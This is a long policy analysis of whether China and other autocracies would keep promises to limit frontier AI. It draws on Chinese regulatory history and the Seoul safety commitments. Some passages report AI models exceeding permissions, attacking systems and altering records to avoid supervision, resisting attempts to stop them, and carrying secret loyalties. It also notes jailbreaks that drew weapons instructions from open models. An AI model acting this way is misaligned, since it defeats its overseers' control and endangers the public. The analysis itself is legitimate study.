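For the partly secure ruler, the actual cost of replacing him lies between 0 and 100 before adoption. If he blocks the technology, citizens replace him whenever the cost is below the 10 per cent they would gain, which happens one time in ten. If he adopts it, the range falls to between −25 and 75. Citizens then replace him only when the cost is negative, but that happens one time in four, so he blocks the technology. A ruler under strong competition adopts it to survive, and a very secure one adopts it because he can collect the extra revenue without risk.

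This pattern fits the railway cases, but it is easier to sort rulers into the three rows after the event than before. Shchukin cautions that there are also many historical counterexamples. If Xi Jinping is as secure as he looks, the model predicts that he will welcome AI. But Beijing's 2020–2022 crackdown on its technology companies looks more like the behaviour of a ruler in the middle row, since those companies had made private citizens rich and influential. Xi may also feel less secure than he looks.

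Foreign threats make rulers less likely to block a technology, because a country that falls behind becomes easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Russia's elite stopped resisting industrialization after the Crimean War, and Japan's after American ships forced the country to open its ports. If the same reasoning applies to an AI race, a ruler who fears American AI will build systems he would otherwise consider too dangerous to his own position. The Russian elite adopted factories and railways knowing the political risk, and suffered for it. A Chinese leader could likewise believe that frontier AI threatens him at home and still break a promise to limit it.

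The comparison with the nineteenth century is weaker because China has nuclear weapons. A country with a nuclear deterrent can fall behind in technology without fearing invasion, unless it expects the other side's AI to find its submarines or disable its missiles. The foreign threat also shrinks if both countries slow down and each believes the other is doing so.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

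In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, new technology always makes the ruler easier to replace. AI may make the ruler harder to replace, and the best evidence that it can comes from Chinese policing. Beraja, Kao and colleagues investigated in *AI-tocracy* (2023) whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress protest, and whether the state's purchases in turn help the companies that make it. According to ScienceBlog, they catalogued 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They combined these with records of the software that facial-recognition companies registered and exported.

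Places that had protests later bought more facial recognition software. Most of the increase came in the quarter after the unrest, and local police also bought more of the high-resolution cameras that the software needs. Richer or faster-growing places might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers also predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but gives police no obvious reason to buy software. This predicted unrest led to similar increases in purchases.

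Testing whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that favoured unrest, and found that it produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests that the result comes from policing and not from some general advantage of modern, well-run places.

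The companies benefited too. Two years after a company won its first contract from police in an area with above-median unrest, it was producing about ten more software products than expected without the contract, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Companies with contracts also became three times as likely to begin exporting, and those without contracts did not seem to suffer. Surveillance also gives the state large amounts of data, which *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) suggests could offset some of the harm that authoritarian rule does to innovation.

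These findings are strong evidence about facial recognition but weaker evidence about frontier AI. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as small inventions rather than major ones, and they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A limit on frontier AI would leave the cameras and software in place, and police could still use existing language models to read messages and flag critics. B therefore includes only the extra control that a more capable model would bring, which may be small for a government that already watches its citizens closely.

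### Governing with fewer people

Unlike cameras, more capable AI could replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The party found other commanders and later put him on trial. But enough refusals like his could end an autocrat's rule, and a ruler who relied on software and autonomous weapons instead of soldiers might not face that risk.

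*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that in the past even a dictator needed thousands of soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person might rule without them. In selectorate terms, the ruling coalition would shrink, so the ruler could pay fewer people and would have even less reason to provide public goods.

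Beraja and colleagues found a modest early sign of such a change. Police departments that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs that use the technology. This is still far from a state that can do without its police. People must also build, repair and direct the machines, and a ruler who replaces 100,000 officers with one AI system becomes very dependent on the people who run it.

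The prospect of AI that reduces a ruler's dependence on generals and security chiefs would also divide his coalition. He might want such AI, but they would lose influence, so they have a selfish reason to support rules that keep humans in command of weapons and police operations, even if they have no interest in AI safety.

### How AI could endanger the ruler who builds it

Chinese regulators have done more to prevent chatbots from producing forbidden output than to address any other danger from AI. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned output that incites people to subvert the state. But an embarrassing answer about Tiananmen is not a serious threat to the party, and filters catch most such answers. The rules do not slow frontier development much, but they force Chinese companies to learn how to control their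 models' output. Similar methods can make a model refuse to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Autocrats lose power mostly to people near them, and advanced AI would make such a rival far more dangerous. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways AI could help a plotter. One person might gain exclusive access to a powerful model, or its developers might give it a secret loyalty that inspections miss and that emerges only after the state relies on the model.

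Breaking a commitment in secret increases this danger, because a ruler who hides a forbidden model from foreign intelligence must also hide it from most of his own government. The few people who work on it would then have a powerful tool and almost nobody to check them. An autocrat who worries about coups may not want to put any small group in that position, even one he picked himself.

Advanced AI also carries a risk of loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists their attempts to stop it. In the worst case everyone dies, including the ruler, but he could lose power well before that if such a system got into the networks through which he commands the army and the police. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocracies may be especially vulnerable, because a power-seeking AI system would need to manipulate only one suspicious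 leader instead of many competing institutions. This argument is speculative, and a suspicious leader may also refuse to trust the system.

Chinese state media now openly discuss early versions of the problem. In October 2026, Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) carried a warning from Hu Naying, an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, about AI that "crosses the line". Hu describes frontier models that went beyond their assigned tasks during tests, entered real systems and altered records to avoid supervision. In its own tests, the academy found that some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu adds that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control, and that some testers had switched off the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

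Advanced AI could also mislead a ruler without disobeying him, as Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022). Autocrats already receive poor information because officials hide bad news and citizens hide their opinions. A model trained on this information will repeat its errors and make them look objective. When the ruler acts on the model's advice, people adjust their behaviour to his policy, which produces new data that seem to confirm the model was right.

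Direct questions in the surveys by Carter, Carter and Schick greatly overstated support for Xi, which shows how large such an error could be. Surveillance can correct some of this, since people find it harder to disguise where they go and whom they meet than what they think. But a ruler can't learn from cameras whether the head of a laboratory is hiding a failed safety test. If bad news about AI doesn't reach him, he will believe that A is lower than it is.

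### What China's security minister fears

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI governance on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. The essay lists six risks that Chen, who is responsible for protecting the regime, sees in AI. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) prints them in the original Chinese.

Chen lists political security first, warning that "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition cheaply and on a large scale. His second risk is cyberattack, for which he names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The third is espionage and leaks, including leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. Fourth, he accuses unnamed countries of using their lead in AI and chips to hold others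 back. The fifth covers problems for government and the law, such as biased algorithms, corrupted training data and decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The sixth is warfare, and he cites the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six is about a Chinese AI system that escapes its operators. The fifth comes closest, but it is about laws that lag behind the technology. In the other five, the danger comes mainly from foreigners, dissidents or careless users. So the threat Chen meant to the regime's political security was AI used by the party's enemies, and slowing China's own frontier work would not protect the party from that.

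If anything, Chen's list is a reason to build AI faster. A government that fears American cyberattacks and military AI will want strong models of its own. Elsewhere in the essay, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen calls for self-reliance, a nationwide mobilisation of resources and a leap in China's AI capabilities. He calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

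The essay appeared online one day after Amodei proposed his slowdown, but it was probably not a reply. It also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), so Chen very likely wrote it before Amodei published his proposal. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* says the essay does not mention the American calls for a slowdown. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Chen linked Amodei's proposal directly to American export controls, but in the passage it quotes, he complains only about the controls.

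Chen's job as security minister is to look for enemies, and Beijing published a separate AI safety framework the same month. Hu's article also shows that technical officials worry about loss of control. But Chen is closer than those officials to the people who would decide whether to break an agreement, and his ministry would be among those briefing them.

### Safety rules that suit a ruler and rules that don't

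Chen's first remedy is the "party's overall leadership", including party control of the internet and data, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. He also wants stronger security reviews, a supervision platform for early warning of risks, and specific laws on AI research, development and use, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. All of these would make AI safer in some respects while also giving the party more power over the companies that build it.

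Registration, like licensing, is therefore easy for an autocrat to accept. Human oversight also suits him if the overseers answer to him, because it keeps AI systems and their programmers from acting without authorization. Hu recommends human confirmation before AI systems carry out operations that involve money, important data or industrial equipment. Hu also wants independent tests before companies release highly autonomous models, but the party could still control testers who are independent of the company.

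Limits on autonomous agents have a similar appeal, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is outside the state's control as well as its owner's. But their economic cost is higher, because China's AI Plus plan relies on agents spreading through the economy, and an agent that needs human approval for each important step saves less labour. Beijing would probably accept strict limits in the army, the power grid and the banks, and much looser ones in shops and offices.

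Foreign inspection is much harder for the regime to accept. Chen's third risk is that foreign intelligence agencies are using AI to gather Chinese secrets, so his ministry would suspect that inspectors in a Chinese laboratory were spies. Inspectors might also learn how far behind China was, or find weaknesses in the systems that protect the regime. An independent regulator would be unwelcome because, to be independent, it would need the power to stop projects the leader wanted, which would make it a rival authority.

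Protected whistleblowers would help a ruler learn when a laboratory hides a dangerous result, but only if they reported to him. He does not want engineers to tell journalists or foreign governments, because a public warning could embarrass him and show others that they can defy their superiors. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and the party lost a chance to learn about the outbreak sooner. An autocrat would probably allow no more than a confidential channel to the central government.

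The commitments a ruler would keep most willingly are mostly ones he would have adopted anyway, so they add little. Registration and human oversight can prevent accidents, but neither stops a state laboratory from training a larger model. The ruler has most reason to refuse commitments that would let outsiders see whether it had done so.

### How much control adds to A and B

A ruler as secure as Xi appears to be would gain little even if AI gave him perfect control, while a coup or an uncontrollable AI system could take away everything he has.

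Suppose that B is 4 and that the ruler would lose 15 points if the other side caught him in time. If he thinks his own unsafe AI adds only 1 point of danger, a secret breach benefits him as long as the chance of timely detection is below about 16 per cent. If he thinks it adds 4 points, a breach never benefits him, even with no chance of detection. A small change in what he believes about loss of control or disloyal insiders could therefore decide whether he breaches the commitment.

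Judging by Chen's essay, the security ministry rates the danger from China's own frontier systems as low. Hu's article suggests that others in the government rate it higher. An incident in a Chinese laboratory would probably persuade more officials of the danger than any foreign warning has, but Farrell, Newman and Wallace give a reason to doubt that China's leaders would receive a full and accurate account of it.

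The foreign threat could outweigh all this. If Xi thought that keeping the promise would let the United States overtake China so completely that his chance of survival fell to 80 per cent, B could be as high as 20. If B were 15 and his own AI posed 4 points of danger, a breach would benefit him at any chance of detection below about 37 per cent. He might accept even worse odds if he cared about Taiwan or China's place in the world as well as his own survival. Beijing's strongest reason to cheat is therefore probably fear of American AI, and the party's wish to control its own citizens is a weaker one.

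## When authoritarian governments have given up growth for safety or control

Nobody can directly measure how much Xi Jinping fears unsafe AI or what he would give up to avoid it, but the choices his government and the one before it made between growth and other goals are evidence. Since 2011, China has accepted slower growth, or the risk of it, to prevent accidents, stop a disease and bring powerful companies under control. So Beijing doesn't always put growth first. But it set the terms of these sacrifices and could end them whenever it liked. The case closest to frontier AI is less encouraging. In 2023, when China was behind the United States, Beijing loosened its rules on generative AI before they took effect.

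### New reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Five days later China's State Council, led by Premier Wen Jiabao, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and planned a thorough inspection of existing ones, as Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011) reported. No Chinese reactor had failed. According to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012), China was the only major nuclear state to suspend approvals of new plants. Germany had no new plants to approve, but it permanently closed eight old reactors.

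The halt was limited. World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants* reports that the government suspended four approved units that were about to start construction and delayed a fifth project. Work continued on 25 other units, and operating reactors kept running. Inspectors took 14 months to assess the country's power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities.

The suspension ended in October 2012, after 19 months, once the government had adopted a safety plan. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reports that the government then planned to approve only a "small number" of projects a year, all of them third-generation designs, which have stronger safety systems. New plants also had to be on the coast until at least 2015. Before Fukushima, officials had talked of as many as 40 projects in the five years to 2015, and at least seven inland provinces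 had applied to host plants, according to Lan (2012), *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*.

China could absorb the losses because nuclear power supplied only about 2 per cent of its electricity and it had plenty of coal. The losses fell mostly on inland provinces and the companies that had prepared sites there, such as Taohuajiang in Hunan and Xianning in Hubei. The inland limit has lasted much longer than the general halt, and in 2025 all of China's commercial reactors were still on the coast. The limit was probably easy to keep because China could build on the coast instead.

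A limit on frontier AI would have a similar advantage if China could keep spreading existing models through its economy. But while coastal reactors produce the same electricity as inland ones, existing models may not be able to do what a rival's new models can.

### Slower trains

On 23 July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring more than 170, according to Caixin's *Bullet Trains Set to Get Speedier* (2017). The usual account, repeated in AFP's *China raises bullet train speed six years after crash* (2017), is that China responded by lowering its top train speed from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour.

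The rail regulator had already decided to lower the speed limit from 1 July, three weeks before the crash, according to Yicai Global's *China to Raise High-Speed Rail Limit Back to 350 Kilometers an Hour*. That February, the party had removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, who had championed very fast trains, in a corruption case. After the crash, the government stopped construction, ordered a nationwide safety review and reduced speeds across the network, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *International High-Speed Rail System Summary*. The crash therefore widened a restraint that officials had already chosen and made it harder to reverse.

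The lower speed limit delayed passengers only slightly. The Beijing–Shanghai line is 1,318 kilometres long, so even a train running at top speed the whole way would take only about 38 minutes longer at 300 km/h than at 350. The halt to construction was more expensive but lasted for a much shorter time.

The speed limit lasted six years. In September 2017 China restored 350 kilometres an hour for 14 trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line and kept the others at 300, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Beijing-Shanghai train speed limit rockets to 350 km/h* (2017). By then the safety case for the limit had weakened. Caixin reports that the trains' fault rate fell by 15 per cent in 2016 and that the national railway's chief engineer saw no technical or safety problem with the higher speed. Bach (2017), in *China Just Relaunched the World's Fastest Train*, attributes the change to China's desire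 to stay ahead in rail and sell trains abroad. Competition helped to end the limit, but only after the railway had become safer over several years.

### The crackdown on technology platforms

In 2020 the Chinese Communist Party began cracking down on companies it had spent a decade encouraging. On 2 November four financial regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders put up at least 30 per cent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. The next day the authorities suspended the public offering of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Over the following year they fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and destroyed most of the private tutoring industry.

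The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the loss in the companies' market value at more than $1 trillion. This figure overstates the direct harm to growth, because share prices can fall without output falling, and American threats to delist Chinese companies also pushed prices down. But the crackdown also frightened people who might have started or funded new companies. In an interview with The Wire China, Zhang said that investment had plummeted and almost nobody new had entered the industry.

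The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) stresses political control and Xi's campaign against the wealth of technology companies as the party's reasons for the crackdown. Zhang thinks it is too simple to call the crackdown an assault on private business. She points out that two badly run private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had already got into serious trouble, and the central bank feared that Ant would be next and that the bank would have to rescue it. These explanations are compatible, because Ant could have been both a financial danger and a rival centre of power.

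The party also thought the crackdown was unlikely to hold the country back, because China's economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021 and its companies led the world in facial recognition. In 2022, growth fell to 3.1 per cent, which the Carnegie paper describes as the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. The property market was also in crisis, and after about two years of the crackdown, the party began to court the same companies again.

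In this case, the party gave up growth and gained power over private companies, which licensing AI laboratories would also give it.

### Zero-Covid

The restraint that cost China's economy the most was the attempt to eliminate Covid-19. From early 2020 the government used lockdowns, mass testing, quarantine and closed borders to stamp out each outbreak. At first this didn't clearly reduce growth compared with letting the virus spread. The economy grew by only 2.3 per cent in 2020 but recovered strongly in 2021, while other countries went through repeated waves of infection.

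The economic cost became clear in the spring of 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived and the authorities locked down Shanghai, a city of 25 million people, for about two months. National output in the second quarter was only 0.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, and China badly missed its growth target of about 5.5 per cent for the year. Xi, who had tied his reputation to the policy, still defended it at the party congress in October. He kept an expensive safety policy for at least half a year after its cost was clear, which counts against the view that a slump quickly makes a ruler abandon such a policy.

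China ended its zero-Covid policy suddenly. On 11 November 2022 the government relaxed some of the rules. On 24 November a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Protests followed in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. On 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining rules.

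The spread of the virus explains the timing of the reversal better than the protests or the economy do. By late November China was recording around 40,000 new infections a day, far more than local officials could trace and isolate, even with many districts locked down. The protests came less than two weeks before the reversal, which suggests that they mattered, but the first relaxation came before them, and the police had little trouble dispersing the crowds. The economy had given the leadership a reason to stop since the spring, so it can't explain why the policy ended in December. According to European officials, Xi told Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, on 1 December that the protesters were mainly frustrated students and that Omicron was less deadly, which made it possible to relax restrictions.

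Most likely, Omicron had made the policy unworkable, the slump had made it unattractive, and the protests brought its end forward by weeks or perhaps a few months. This judgement is based on timing, because no outsider knows what the leaders said to each other.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the protests were decisive, a frontier limit would be less likely to be dropped than zero-Covid was, because crowds are unlikely to demand a larger training run. If the slump was decisive, the limit would be in danger only when the economy was weak. But if the government gave up because the policy had stopped working, a frontier limit could collapse quickly once Beijing decided that others were building dangerous models anyway. Beijing also might not prepare for the change. In 2022 it lifted the restrictions in winter, before many of the oldest people had received a booster.

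### The 2023 rules on generative AI

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as zero-Covid was collapsing, and showed that Chinese companies were behind. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English in *Translation*. The final version, which made important changes to the draft, came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The AGORA archive has the full text under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

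| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Covers research, development and use, as well as services to the public, though the wording is ambiguous | Exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
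| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must act promptly, including by retraining, and report the content, but have no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service before it opens to the public | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
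| User profiling | Forbidden | No explicit ban |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies, and suspension or termination of the service | No fines of its own, but possible suspension and penalties under other laws |
| Socialist values | Content must reflect them | Providers and users must uphold them |

The accuracy rules mattered much more than the fine, which was only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Language models make things up, and developers train them on more internet text than anyone can fully check. The Carnegie paper calls the draft's standard effectively impossible to meet. Zhang describes the change as a move from strict compliance to something closer to a negligence standard, under which a company that takes reasonable care is not at fault merely because its model produces an error.

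Dropping the three-month deadline also saved companies money, because retraining a large model is expensive. The new exemption for work inside companies and laboratories may be the most important change for frontier AI, because a developer could train a dangerous model and use it privately without coming under these rules.

The final rules were stricter than the draft in some ways. Sun and Zeng note in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that companies now had to give inspectors technical and data support, whereas the draft had asked mainly for descriptions. The regulator also kept its power to vet services that could influence public opinion. Beijing generally relaxed the demands that would have slowed developers and kept those that protected the party.

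### Why the rules softened

Chinese companies lobbied for many of these changes. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft, pressed quietly for looser terms. Legal scholars and researchers held roundtables and published specific proposed amendments. Sun and Zeng think that comments from institutes linked to the industry ministry, and from SenseTime, Xiaomi and several other companies, also influenced the text.

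These companies had allies inside the government. The CAC wrote the draft to control information, but six other bodies co-signed the final version, including the ministries for science and industry. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed second, and signing order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, according to the Carnegie paper. Zhang interprets the softer text as a victory for officials who wanted growth over those who wanted regulation.

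Timing also helped the officials who wanted growth. Youth unemployment reached a record high the month before the final rules came out. The American chip controls imposed in October 2022 looked as if they might cripple Chinese AI, though companies' stockpiles and new chips that complied with the controls later reduced their effect. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI law (not the Zhang quoted above), summed up the mood with a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

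Enforcement was mild as well. Regulators approved services from 11 companies within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, and more than 40 models by January 2024. Baidu's founder counted 238 models in the country. Lawyers told Angela Zhang that since late 2023 many companies had only needed to register their security assessments with a local office instead of waiting for a licence.

In this episode, a safety rule would have slowed Chinese companies that were trying to catch up with American ones, and Beijing softened it within about three months, without a protest or a change of leader. That doesn't show that Beijing would give up protection from a catastrophe. The draft was mostly about what chatbots say, and no company could have met its accuracy rule, so part of the softening corrected a mistake. A government that publishes a strict draft and asks for comments may also expect to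 soften it.

### Too little, then too much

Angela Zhang explains these reversals by Chinese officials' career incentives. Officials answer to their superiors, not voters, so they watch for signs of what the top leaders want. Regulators leave an industry alone while the leaders favour it, even if competitors complain. Once the leaders signal that they want a campaign, every agency tries to prove its loyalty and expand its authority, and few courts or companies can resist. The damage then alarms the leaders, who tell the agencies to ease off. Zhang sees this pattern in the platform crackdown, the pandemic and the property market.

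In 2024 Zhang placed AI at the start of this cycle, when regulators do too little. She told The Wire China that regulators were very unlikely to take aggressive action against any large AI company. According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she also said that a massive abuse of AI that threatened social stability could lead to a sudden tightening. Zhang warns that the government can act forcefully in a crisis, but that by then the problem may be hard or costly to reverse.

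The Carnegie paper focuses instead on how China's leaders see the country's technological position. When they think China is weak, they use technology to drive growth, and when they think it is strong, they tighten control. This fits the strict controls of 2020 to 2022 and their loosening after ChatGPT. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the leaders' next move harder to predict, because it raised their confidence while the economy was still weak. Since 2017, their confidence and the economy had usually risen and fallen together.

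In Zhang's account, an AI commitment depends on an incident or a signal from top leaders. The Carnegie account implies that China should be most willing to accept limits when its laboratories are close to the frontier and its economy is healthy. If so, a larger American lead would make Chinese restraint less likely, even if it gave the United States more bargaining power. But both theories explain only a handful of past policy swings, and neither has been tested much.

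### China's AI rules since 2023

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *China* reported in 2023 that China's State Council had put a general AI law on its legislative plan that year. The government then delayed the law and chose to adjust its existing rules step by step. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a short AI provision that supports both research and better monitoring of risks.

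Chinese regulators have continued to issue narrower rules. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate people and maintain emotional relationships with users. A University of Cologne blog post describes these as the first national rules of their kind and says they treat emotional dependence as a separate risk. The rules also seem to have had an effect, as the South China Morning Post reported in July that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing products (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026).

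Beijing gave up some business from companion chatbots, a popular product, because it worried about what they did to users. This is a counterexample to the idea that it acts only after a disaster. But companion chatbots are an application, and removing an application does not make a laboratory's next model less capable. A frontier limit would require Beijing to hold back the model itself while keeping the applications.

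The rules are less developed for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes China's safeguards as still "emerging". He also argues that China built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. Still, when the AI developer Zhipu filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more sets of rules, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). If Sheehan is right, China's record of regulating AI is little evidence of whether it would accept a rule that did slow innovation.

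### The missing rival

In all of these cases the government acted, so they make it look more cautious than it is. A fair test would also count the times it saw a danger and did nothing, but those are harder to find. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, describes one. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and state-run industry associations have long known that criminals could misuse them. As of late 2025, neither the companies nor the associations had offered a concrete fix. The group argues that any fix would make the models less accessible, which would conflict with an open-source strategy that Beijing has pursued since 2021. In its own tests, the group used simple tricks to get detailed instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax from DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

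Most of the large sacrifices also followed a visible event. The Fukushima and Wenzhou accidents were on television, and hospitals in Wuhan were full before the first lockdown. With frontier AI, there may be no such warning, or the first clear warning may be the disaster itself. Fukushima suggests that the accident need not happen in China, since Beijing stopped approving reactors because of a failure in Japan. A serious American AI accident could have a similar effect, although Chinese officials could blame it on American carelessness.

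Most importantly, China made none of these large sacrifices while a foreign rival was ready to gain a decisive advantage from its restraint. More French reactors in 2011 would not have made China less safe. China lost some prestige and perhaps exports by slowing its trains, but no country could use faster trains to threaten it. The generative AI rules come closest to the conditions of an AI race, and Beijing relaxed them. One case can't settle the matter, especially since China was acting alone in 2023 and an agreement would slow the United States too. But it deserves more weight than the reactors or the trains because it is the only one where holding back would have left China further behind the United States in AI.

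China also made none of these sacrifices to keep a promise to another country. It could reverse them openly, so it had little reason to cheat in secret. The cases are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to give up than of whether it keeps its commitments. They suggest that it can bear a real economic loss for months or years, but also that a limit on AI would need terms for when China's economy weakens or its laboratories fall behind.

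## What China, the Gulf states and Russia have promised on frontier AI

By the end of November 2026, no authoritarian government was known to have promised to hold back a frontier model. China had agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States, to exchange warnings about incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had accepted conditions on their use of American chips, and Russia had promised almost nothing. The most demanding promises came from companies, a few of which had said they would stop developing a model in an extreme case.

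### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. It would not develop or release a model if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The companies agreed to publish frameworks describing these measures before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

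To keep a promise not to develop a dangerous model, a company would have to pause its own development, which would be expensive. But each company chooses its own thresholds for what counts as too dangerous, with advice from its home government where appropriate. In an authoritarian state, that advice may be hard to distinguish from an order. The commitments also include no penalty for setting thresholds so high that they have no effect.

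Three of the original signatories came from authoritarian states. Zhipu AI, now also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing start-up. G42 is an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and builds the Falcon models. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, joined later. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He doubts that they stayed away only from lack of interest.

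G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, published its frontier AI safety framework in February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and G42 promises to pause further development of a dangerous model that it cannot secure well enough. This is close to a promise by the state, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. However, G42's models have been well behind the American frontier, so it has probably not had to choose between keeping to its thresholds and having a product it wanted.

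METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included nine of the 13 original signatories from democracies, but only G42 of the three from authoritarian states. Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute and MiniMax were missing, as were IBM, Mistral, Inflection and Samsung. There are too few companies to prove much about political systems, but neither of the Chinese signatories had met the easiest part of the promise, publishing a framework.

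Since January 2026, American companies have had another reason to keep that part of the promise. A California law now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. China has no equivalent law, so Zhipu and MiniMax risk only their reputations if they break the promise.

### The Chinese companies' own pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the pledge. Singer compared it with the Seoul text and found some identical language. In both, companies promise red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something dangerous), openness about what their models can do, and staff responsible for safety. The Chinese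 pledge has more detail on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on safeguards for models that anyone can download.

The Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds or to stop at them. A company can therefore test a model, find that it gives useful help with a biological weapon, and release it without clearly breaking the pledge. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would not repeat its crackdown on technology companies. Chinese law already required some of the promised testing for public chatbots.

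The ministry's backing makes the pledge more important than its wording suggests. Singer notes that the same alliance produced voluntary recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the government follows the same course with frontier AI, the companies' pledge could become a binding rule on testing, though the pledge contains no red line for that rule to enforce.

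In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with such "red lines", which no model should cross, and "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards. The framework is a recommendation, so none of the 17 companies has to adopt it.

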